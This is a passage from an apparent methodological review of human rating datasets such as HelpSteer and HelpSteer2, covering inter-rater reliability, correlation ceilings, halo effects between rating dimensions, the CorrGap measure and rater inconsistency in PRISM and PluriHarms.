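| ArmoRM | HelpSteer | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| DPA | HelpSteer | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| URM | HelpSteer2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | HelpSteer in the pool of candidate data | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1-8B) | HelpSteer2 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Tulu 3 | neither | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The two models trained on HelpSteer take the top two places on HelpSteer, and the two trained on HelpSteer2 take the top two on HelpSteer2, though one of them only narrowly. DPA falls from second place on HelpSteer to last on HelpSteer2. Six models are not much evidence. Training on a dataset may teach a model real skill with that kind of prompt, but it could also teach the model the habits of that dataset's raters, which testing on new responses scored by the same raters would not reveal. The training and test data may also overlap directly, since the older Skywork model's training data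 contain 94 of the 511 distinct opening prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set.

### Which reliability figure to use

The figure that belongs in the formula is the reliability of the reference that the researcher actually uses. If this is the mean of k raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability from that of a single rater, ρ₁:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Estimating the reliability of a mean rating from that of a single rater assumes that the raters' errors are independent and equally large. The mean can be much more reliable than a single rater. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how the brain represents meaning, reliability across three conditions ranged from about 0.25 to 0.40 for single raters and from 0.72 to 0.84 for eight-rater means. In the most reliable condition, a researcher who used the single-rater figure for the eight-rater means would put the highest possible correlation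 with those means at 0.63 instead of 0.92.

A third quantity is the correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses it to define human-level performance. This level is much lower than the best possible performance, so a method can beat a typical rater and still have much room to improve. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), for example, 80 trained raters judged the fluency of language learners, and one rater's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the consensus. The consensus was so reliable that a perfect method could have reached 0.99.

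For HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give three figures for a single rater:

- 0.48 across all raters, which implies 0.73 for the mean of three
- 0.62 for "one annotator against the others", which would imply 0.83
- 0.78 across the three raters kept for each response

The second figure is too high to use as the single-rater reliability ρ₁ if, as the wording suggests, it is the correlation between one rater and the mean of the others. With a true single-rater reliability of 0.48, one rater would correlate at about 0.56 with the mean of two others and 0.61 with the mean of four. For the reliability of the mean of three raters, 0.73 is therefore a safer estimate than 0.83.

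Choosing which raters to keep inflates the third figure. If five people picked scores from 0 to 4 at random, three of them would be within one point of each other about 89% of the time. About a fifth of the samples had five raters, judging by the average of 3.41 raters per sample. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski accept that none of their figures describes the published label exactly, because that label is the rounded mean of three selected raters' scores.

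None of this affects how methods rank against a single reference, because the correction divides every correlation by the same number. It does matter for claims about how close a method is to the limit. Correcting a correlation of 0.60 gives 0.70 if the reliability is 0.73, but 0.66 if it is 0.83. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with short questionnaires, where underestimated reliabilities inflated the corrected correlations.

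The limit can also be very uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges on occupational tasks, split the raters at random and correlated the two halves' average scores for each occupation. The median correlation was 0.049, which implies a limit of about 0.30. The reported interval for that correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, implies a limit between 0.14 and 0.40.

Noise in the ratings does not fully explain every weak result. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), the reliability of a single rating was 0.138, but correcting for noise raised the model's correlation with the mean human rating only from 0.262 to 0.355.

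### Reliability by dimension

HelpSteer2's raters agreed much more about some dimensions than others. The first column below is from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski and has the same ambiguous definition as the 0.62 above. The other columns are from Wang and colleagues, who measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. The weighting counts a four-point gap between ratings sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

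| Dimension | One rater against the others | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

Part of the rise in kappa is a real improvement, since Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines on points such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. But the filtering would raise kappa even if nobody had become a better rater, because it also removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others and eventually dropped about 10% of the samples. The first and last kappas for helpfulness, 0.465 and 0.791, are close to the single-rater reliabilities of 0.48 for all raters and 0.78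 for those kept.

The last filter used only the helpfulness ratings, yet it raised kappa for correctness by 0.08, nearly as much as for helpfulness. Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. Raters who disagree about helpfulness evidently tend to disagree about correctness too, so they may not be scoring the two separately.

Coherence has the lowest reliability, probably because the responses differ little in coherence, not because raters are especially careless about it. Reliability depends on the size of the rating errors relative to the real differences between responses, and most responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent. The average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. Measured in points, the errors for coherence are probably no larger than those for helpfulness. The same raters' coherence scores would be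 more reliable on a set of responses that included more rambling ones.

Taken at face value, the table's figures imply a maximum correlation with a single rater's scores of 0.51 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness, so each dimension needs its own limit. A correlation of 0.45 would be close to the best possible for coherence but mediocre for helpfulness.

Other dimension ratings have similar problems. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored model-written interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, and single-rater reliability ranged from 0.49 to 0.55. This measure ignores constant differences in leniency between raters, which would count as error in HelpSteer2 because different people score different responses there.

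### Comparing ratings across prompts

Ranking responses to many prompts in one list requires a 3 on one prompt to mean the same as a 3 on another. One way to examine this is to calculate the between-prompt variance share, the fraction of the variation in ratings that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. If the share is 1, all responses to a prompt get the same score, and if it is 0, knowing one response's score doesn't help predict the score of another response to the same prompt.

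Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate these shares for the training sets of both datasets:

| Dimension | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Complexity | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.46 | 0.00 |

In HelpSteer's validation set, the share for helpfulness is 0.26. Random error lowers the share, but it cannot explain the difference between the datasets. Correcting for it leaves HelpSteer2's share at 0.02 and raises HelpSteer's to between 0.32 and 0.55. The range is wide because HelpSteer has only one rater per response, so its reliability has to be estimated from HelpSteer2.

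One possible cause is the rating procedure. HelpSteer2's raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and Wang and colleagues wanted a large difference in quality to produce a large difference in scores. Raters may therefore have scored one response above the middle of their range and the other below it, whatever the prompt. The two helpfulness scores for a prompt have a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), even though a lenient rater would raise both.

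The responses are another possible cause. A single model wrote all of HelpSteer's responses, so it could give four bad answers to a prompt that was too hard for it. HelpSteer2's two responses always come from different sources, which include human writers and models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. The raters were different too, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say that they cannot separate these causes. To separate them, comparable groups of raters would have to score the same responses, one group singly and the other in pairs.

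Until then, HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores are better suited to comparing responses to the same prompt than responses to different prompts. A single correlation over the whole dataset penalises any method whose scores vary with the prompt. The scores of all six reward models above do, with between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.64 on HelpSteer2's validation set. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings, the newer Skywork model's correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer2 but stayed at 0.45 on HelpSteer.

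Subtracting each prompt's average from HelpSteer's ratings discards useful information. If the four responses to each prompt are split into two pairs, the pairs' average ratings correlate at 0.38, so some prompts get better answers than others. This is one reason Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use HelpSteer as the main test in their experiments on selecting responses across prompts.

### Noise or a difference in values

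The error model counts every departure from the average as error, including a rater's considered opinion. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often raters disagree about which of two responses is better. They left out pairs where all the raters chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By this rule, raters disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, where the preferences come from differences in helpfulness scores. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

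They then drew up a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset and tested it on another 50 from each. A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
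| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the responses rather than asking the raters, and their agreement with each other was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6). If one response is much longer than the other, a disagreement will look like it is about verbosity even if one of the raters was careless. The table therefore shows that reasonable people *could* have disagreed about most of these pairs, but not that they did.

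Separating the two requires a more detailed model. The score that rater j gives response i is

Rᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + Pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where P is the rater's lasting difference of opinion about that response and e is a slip that would not recur. One rating per person cannot separate P from e, although a second rating by the same person on another day could. Averaging over more raters shrinks both terms at the same rate.

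When a rating is a mistake, the researcher wants averaging to reduce its effect. Averaging works best when raters are trying to report the same fact and make independent mistakes. HelpSteer2's complexity scale is a fairly good example, because raters judge how much expertise a response reflects, not whether that much is desirable. They nevertheless agree less about complexity than about helpfulness, so low agreement alone is poor evidence of a difference in values.

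Averaging can give the wrong score even for factual questions. Suppose a response contains a subtle error that most raters miss, and three raters score its correctness 4, 4 and 1. The average is 3, although the rater who gave the 1 is right. Adding more raters wouldn't correct this, because most of them would miss the error too.

When raters want different things, the mean rating may not match anyone's opinion. A response that gets a 4 from half the raters and a 0 from the other half has the same mean as one that gets a 2 from everyone. The mean also depends on who the raters are, so changing the proportion who like short answers can change which response has the higher mean.

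An averaged reference can also hide the strengths of a method that detects disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2's ratings, including some that predict a distribution of scores for each response. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on majority choices agreed with individual raters' preferences 68.3% of the time, and one of the distributional models agreed 68.4% of the time. They differed more on a test of distinguishing strongly disputed pairs from those where raters agreed. The Bradley–Terry model scored 0.48 on this test, where 0.5 is chance, and the distributional one scored 0.58. Another distributional model scored 0.65, with a slightly lower accuracy of 65.9%. Accuracy alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer either distributional model.

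Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that such variation should be preserved for its own sake. They distinguish it from annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. They recommend choosing raters as in a survey, with quotas that match a defined population, and publishing every individual rating. They accept that some situations call for a single decision, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but record dissenting opinions. Researchers could similarly report how well each method matches the average rating and, separately, how well it matches the raters who disagreed with that average.

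## Re-analysis of rating data: whether raters score the dimensions separately

A rater who likes a response may give it high scores on every dimension, even those where it is mediocre. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the scores for separate dimensions. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that people's ratings of others' separate qualities were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves could plausibly be.

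A high correlation between dimensions does not prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. For example, a model that gets its facts right usually writes coherently too. In a 1981 review, William Cooper called this real correlation "true halo" and the correlation that raters add in error "illusory halo".

### Why overlapping dimensions make a weak test

Either way, strong correlations make it hard to compare aggregation methods that weight the dimensions differently. Suppose that two dimensions have the same spread and a correlation of r. One composite gives nine tenths of the weight to the first dimension, and another gives nine tenths to the second. The correlation between the composites is then

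(0.18(1 − r) + r) / (0.82(1 − r) + r)

| Correlation between the dimensions | Correlation between the composites | Pairs of responses that the composites rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 34% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.94 | 0.96 | 9% |

The last column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. In the bottom row, two methods with nearly opposite priorities agree on 91% of pairs. Most of the other pairs are close, so rating errors could easily decide which method appears better. The ratings can still show that a good method beats a poor one, but they provide little evidence about which weights are right.

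### Correlations in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The last two rows of that table use the actual correlations between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report how each of the other dimensions correlates with helpfulness:

| Dimension | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
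| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Raters score at least some of the five dimensions in HelpSteer2 separately. Adding the correctness score to the helpfulness score gives a composite that correlates at 0.99 with helpfulness alone, so including correctness makes little difference. Adding verbosity instead lowers the correlation to 0.87. HelpSteer2 is therefore much better for distinguishing methods that treat verbosity differently than for distinguishing methods that differ in how they trade helpfulness against correctness.

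Wang and colleagues think correctness became a stronger predictor because nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent, so differences in helpfulness depend mainly on factual accuracy. Averaging several raters' scores may also have contributed, since it removes some of the random error that weakens correlations.

The definitions overlap too, because helpfulness is an overall rating. To get a 4 for correctness under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response must be accurate, complete the task and include every necessary detail. A response that misses the point of the prompt should get a 0 for both helpfulness and correctness. Raters who followed these instructions perfectly would produce a high correlation between the two even without a halo effect.

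However, overlapping definitions cannot fully explain a correlation of 0.94. If a rater's errors on the two dimensions were unrelated, the correlation between the averaged scores could not exceed their reliability, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The reliability of the helpfulness scores is about 0.73 when estimated from all the raters and 0.91 from the three kept for each response, and agreement on correctness is almost the same. The observed correlation is higher than both estimates, so a rater who scores a response's helpfulness higher than other raters do must also tend to score its correctness higher.

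This could be a halo effect. The guidelines let raters mark themselves as unsure when they cannot verify the key information in a response, and a rater in that position has little except a general impression on which to base the scores. But a rater who spots a factual error that the others missed would also lower both scores, and would be right to do so.

### Comparing raters and dimensions together

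Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate these causes in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod comparison. It measures several traits by several methods and checks whether the correlations follow the traits or the methods. For rating data, the traits are the dimensions and the raters take the place of the methods. At least two raters must score every response on at least two dimensions. The researcher then:

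1. correlates two raters' scores on the same dimension, to check that they perceive something in common
2. correlates one rater's scores on two different dimensions
3. correlates one rater's scores on one dimension with another rater's scores on the other dimension
4. compares the results of steps 2 and 3.

A rater's private impression of a response can raise the correlation in step 2, but not the one in step 3, where the two scores come from different people. These invented figures show two datasets that look identical to anyone who has only one rater per response:

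| Scores compared (illustrative figures) | Dataset with a real correlation | Dataset with a halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and correctness, different raters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and coherence, same rater | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correctness and coherence, different raters | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the left-hand dataset, it makes no difference whether the two scores come from the same person, so the correlation is a property of the responses. In the right-hand one, most of it disappears when the scores come from different people. To see how much, write the score that rater j gives response i on dimension k as

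Rᵢⱼₖ = Tᵢₖ + Hᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

where T is the consensus score on that dimension, H is the rater's private impression of the response, which affects all dimensions equally, and e is independent error. The difference between the last two rows is the share of the variance due to H, which is 0 on the left and 0.30 on the right. Dividing the last row by the first corrects for rating errors and gives the correlation between the consensus scores. This is 0.80 on the left and only 0.20 on the right.

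With three raters, the correlation between the mean scores rises to 0.60 in the dataset on the left, because averaging reduces the independent errors. It falls to 0.30 in the dataset on the right, because averaging also reduces the private impressions. The correlation is higher in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, as one would expect if raters share it, but the responses and the rating procedure also changed.

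HelpSteer's single ratings can fill in only the middle row of the table, but a researcher could fill in every row using the individual HelpSteer2 ratings that Zhang and colleagues released.

The comparison cannot detect a halo effect that all raters share without outside evidence, such as an answer key. If a confident tone leads every rater to raise every score, the shared impression becomes part of the consensus and looks like a real correlation. The comparison also mistakes accurate ratings for a halo effect when one rater notices flaws that others miss and correctly marks a response down on two dimensions.

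### Essays, tutoring feedback and summaries

Studies of other kinds of text have found everything from almost identical scores across dimensions to almost unrelated ones.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty trained raters had given every essay an overall rating, then scored it on ten dimensions. The researchers kept the 12 raters whose scores best fitted a statistical model of rater severity and essay quality, and combined their scores into a reference standard for each dimension. The overall reference score had a rank correlation of 0.993 with complexity, 0.982 with logicality and 0.976 with willingness to communicate.

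They then compared individual raters and language models with the reference scores. Asking for an overall rating often predicted a dimension better than asking about the dimension itself:

| Score given | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater, asked about the dimension | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| One human rater, asked for an overall rating | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
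| GPT-4.1, asked about the dimension | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for an overall rating | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Two other models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, did better with the overall rating on only one dimension, willingness to communicate. Even so, a method can match these dimension scores very well without separating the dimensions at all.

Bannò and colleagues suggest that both the halo effect and real correlations are responsible. Impressions particular to one rater can't explain much of it, because averaging 12 raters would remove most of their effect. The remaining explanations are impressions that the raters share and real correlations, since a student with good English tends to do well on everything. Asking for the overall rating first may have encouraged shared impressions, but no comparison group scored the dimensions first.

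The researchers tested whether the dimension scores contain anything beyond general proficiency by putting all dimensions on a common scale and subtracting each essay's average. They counted a dimension as a weakness if it fell unusually far below that average and as a strength if it was unusually far above. On a measure of accuracy for which random guessing scores about 12, the three language models averaged between 28 and 34 for weaknesses and between 32 and 36 for strengths. The models had no part in producing the reference scores, so some of the differences between dimensions are probably real. The margin over guessing is somewhat inflated because the researchers report the result at the best cut-off for each dimension. A single human rater scored 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths, but had an advantage as one of the 12 raters behind the reference standard.

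Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, had three researchers judge 200 pieces of feedback that language models had written on computer science assignments. The researchers' judgements on many of the 16 dimensions were positively correlated. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on some of these judgements and used it to score 2,000 other pieces of feedback. Most of the correlations between its scores on different dimensions were close to zero. The team concludes that people judge feedback as a whole, in line with a halo effect, while the model applies each dimension separately.

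I don't think the comparison supports this conclusion. The people and the model scored different feedback, and the model gave nearly everything top marks for content. Average content scores for the ten tutors ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. The human correlations may also be too high. After scoring 16 pieces together, the three researchers divided up the rest, so a lenient researcher would raise the scores on every dimension for their share of the sample, which would inflate the correlations between dimensions.

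Low correlations between dimensions are also poor evidence of careful scoring, because a judge that picks numbers at random produces them too. The scores must agree with another rater's on the same dimension, as in the first step of Campbell and Fiske's comparison. On content quality, the trained model's kappa with the human labels was 0.32, compared with an average of 0.49 for the human coders on their shared sample.

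An older result suggests the opposite. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, against 0.315 for human experts. The paper attributes the higher correlation to anchoring, in which scores the model has already written can influence the ones it generates next.

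In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5, they moved the coherence score from first to last place in the output. Its correlation with the experts' coherence scores was 0.400 in first place, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in last. This is consistent with anchoring, but the drop is too small to show that anchoring explains most of the 0.979. The human figure may also understate how closely the two qualities are related, because the experts gave most summaries a high score for consistency.

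The model in the tutoring study also produced all its scores at once, so the output format cannot explain why the two studies of language models disagree. However, that model had learned from human labels and used scales with only two or three levels, with most scores near the top. GPT-4 had no such training and scored from 1 to 10. The human scores were for different kinds of text. A summary can easily be faithful but badly organised, whereas the skills behind a good essay tend to develop together. The essay scores were also averages of 12 raters, which strengthens any correlation the raters share. None of these studies shows that people are generally better or worse than language models at scoring dimensions separately.

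### CorrGap

In August 2026, Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, proposed a measure that does not treat every correlation between dimensions as a fault. CorrGap tests whether an LLM judge becomes less accurate when a text is good on one dimension and bad on others. For relevance, say, the calculation works like this:

1. Convert the human scores on each dimension to percentiles.
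2. For each text, take the gap between its percentile for relevance and its average percentile on the other dimensions.
3. Among texts with the same human score for relevance, put the half with the larger gaps in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group.
4. Correlate the judge's relevance scores with the human ones in each group. CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations.

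A judge that looks only at relevance should do equally well in both groups, while one that is swayed by general quality will do worse on the uneven texts. Splitting the texts within each score level keeps the range of human scores similar in the two groups. This matters because a difference in range would itself change the correlations.

Li and Chaturvedi checked CorrGap on FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into small claims and looks for each one in the source. Style should barely affect it. With three models, FactScore's gaps for consistency were between 0.05 and 0.06, and none was statistically significant. An ordinary LLM judge that explains its reasoning before giving a score had significant gaps of 0.12 to 0.22.

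They then tested ten models on summaries, chat replies and stories, and found significant gaps for every model. The gap still averaged 0.15 for GPT-5.4 mini, which had the best balance of accuracy and independence. Telling judges to ignore the other dimensions did not reliably help. Deleting irrelevant points from a judge's written reasoning and asking for a new score reduced the average gap by about 0.02.

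All of this treats the human scores as correct. If the raters are subject to a halo effect, they will give a relevant but badly organised summary a low score for relevance as well as for organisation. A judge that correctly separates the two qualities will then appear less accurate than one that shares the raters' bias.

Li and Chaturvedi considered this possibility and reasoned that a strong halo effect would influence some raters more than others, so raters would agree much less about the uneven texts. Agreement was similar in the two groups, and they concluded that the human scores are less likely to have this problem. But if bad organisation lowers every rater's relevance score, the raters will agree on scores that are wrong. Like the multitrait-multimethod comparison, the check can't detect a halo effect that all raters share. The uneven texts may also be the wrong group to check, since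 the halo effect makes scores more even.

Random errors in the human scores could also create a gap even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that relevance and overall quality always match and that half the texts are good and half are bad. The human relevance score is wrong for 20% of the good texts and 20% of the bad ones, and the other human scores are correct. The texts with wrong scores all look uneven, so they fall into the uneven group, where they make up 40% of the texts. A perfect judge then has a correlation of 1 with the human relevance scores in the even group and 0.2 in the uneven group, a CorrGap of 0.8.

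Raters agreed with each other to a similar degree, which suggests that the real effect is much smaller, because a group with many mistakes should show lower agreement. FactScore's small gap is also reassuring, though it covers only one dimension of one dataset. Li and Chaturvedi's tests with simulated scores cannot settle the question, because they start from the human scores and assume those are correct.

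Researchers comparing aggregation methods face the same problem if they test only on responses with uneven scores, where the choice of weights matters most. These responses will include a disproportionate share of rating errors. Splitting the raters helps here too. Researchers can use one rater's scores to select the uneven responses and the other raters' scores as the reference standard. The first rater's errors then affect which responses are tested, but not which method ranks first.

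## Controlled rating studies: how stable the scores are

Repeating a rating task with the same people helps separate their lasting opinions from slips. Changing one feature of the task, such as the wording of a prompt or the tone of a response, shows whether that feature also affects the scores.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants return after three days and judge the same pairs of responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate to expect if each choice matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time and the mismatches are independent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a method that perfectly predicted everyone's usual preference would then agree with only 80% of their choices.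 The sample is small, so the true retest rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 79%. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one response "much better".

Pooling many judgements removes most of these slips. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people about advertisements in chatbot responses. Random halves of its data gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97.

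There is less evidence about how stable scores are on separate dimensions. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two responses were overall, in form and in meaning, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The scores for form and meaning look slightly more stable, but a difference of two or three judgements could easily be chance, and results for similarity ratings may not apply to quality ratings.

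### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way to train a language model on people's judgements. The argument draws on survey research, especially the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times.

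They distinguish four kinds of response, which they illustrate with cases where a PRISM participant scored the same response differently on different occasions:

| Kind of response | Where the rating comes from | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
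| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A response that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
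| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection got 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

They propose four checks to tell these apart:

- Temporal consistency: the rater scores the same item at two different times. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency: the rater scores two wordings of the same request. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
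- Order consistency: the rater sees the same responses in a different order. Changes suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts.
- Cross-item consistency: the rater scores different items that involve the same value. Unrelated scores suggest that the rater has no coherent position.

These are checks of reliability, not validity. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all four.

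### Repeated responses in PRISM

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed for such checks, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figure may count some differences between responses as changes of mind. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater scored two different responses, which may have deserved different scores.

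The count of 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 also conflicts with the paper's robustness check, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. The paper does not explain the difference. The larger count may consist mostly of one person's scores for different models' answers to the same prompt. Some of the figures reported with the smaller count seem to belong to the larger one. For example, the reported average difference across all candidate pairs is 23.7 points. If only 136 of 683 pairs differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by more than 58 points on average.

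Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The 44 pairs do not show how often ratings change, because the researchers selected them from pairs that differed by at least 15 points. Estimating that rate would require the number of identical repeats that received similar scores, which the paper does not give.

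The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This pattern results partly from the coding, which asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that content, although the researchers take it as support for their categories. A rater could also have a reason for scoring the same greeting differently, for instance if it appeared beside a livelier one the first time and a duller one the second.

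### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its students.

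The count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes all seven. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a rater should. These raters were probably responding to a real difference.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test:

| Request | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differ by more than 15 | By more than 30 |
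|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 11% | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 42% | 24% |

Overall, 29% of the paired scores differ by more than 15 points. For the app, raters' scores moved in both directions and the means barely changed, so averaging many raters would remove most of the effect. For the reactor, the mean fell by 15 points, which averaging would not correct.

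One researcher judged whether the wordings were equivalent. The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which might sound more legitimate. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, only one of two reworded pairs showed a statistically significant shift.

### Removing inconsistent raters

To study the effect on combined verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to another measure of inconsistency, which does not use repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated

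inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same rater's scores on random prompts

Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those above it. The paper's abstract presents this difference between the two groups as the shift in mean ratings caused by filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent group would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if the groups are equal in size.

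Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency, but the ratio can also be high for someone whose views are stable. Suppose a theme contains mild and severe requests. A strict rater scores them all 100, while a more lenient rater gives the mild requests 20 and the severe ones 100. The lenient rater has a lower mean and a wider spread within the theme, but might give the same scores a month later.

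The paper also reports that filtering out the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation in the appendix repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a verdict of harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, and 17 of PluriHarms's 150 would be 11%, so it is unclear where the 18.6% comes from.

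Some flips are expected when one half of the raters is stricter than the other. The result therefore shows that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but it does not show that the remaining raters' verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Other explanations for the inconsistency

Raters may have been inconsistent because they were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this explanation because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the prompt. But passing a check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment, and people may well pay less attention to greetings than to difficult questions.

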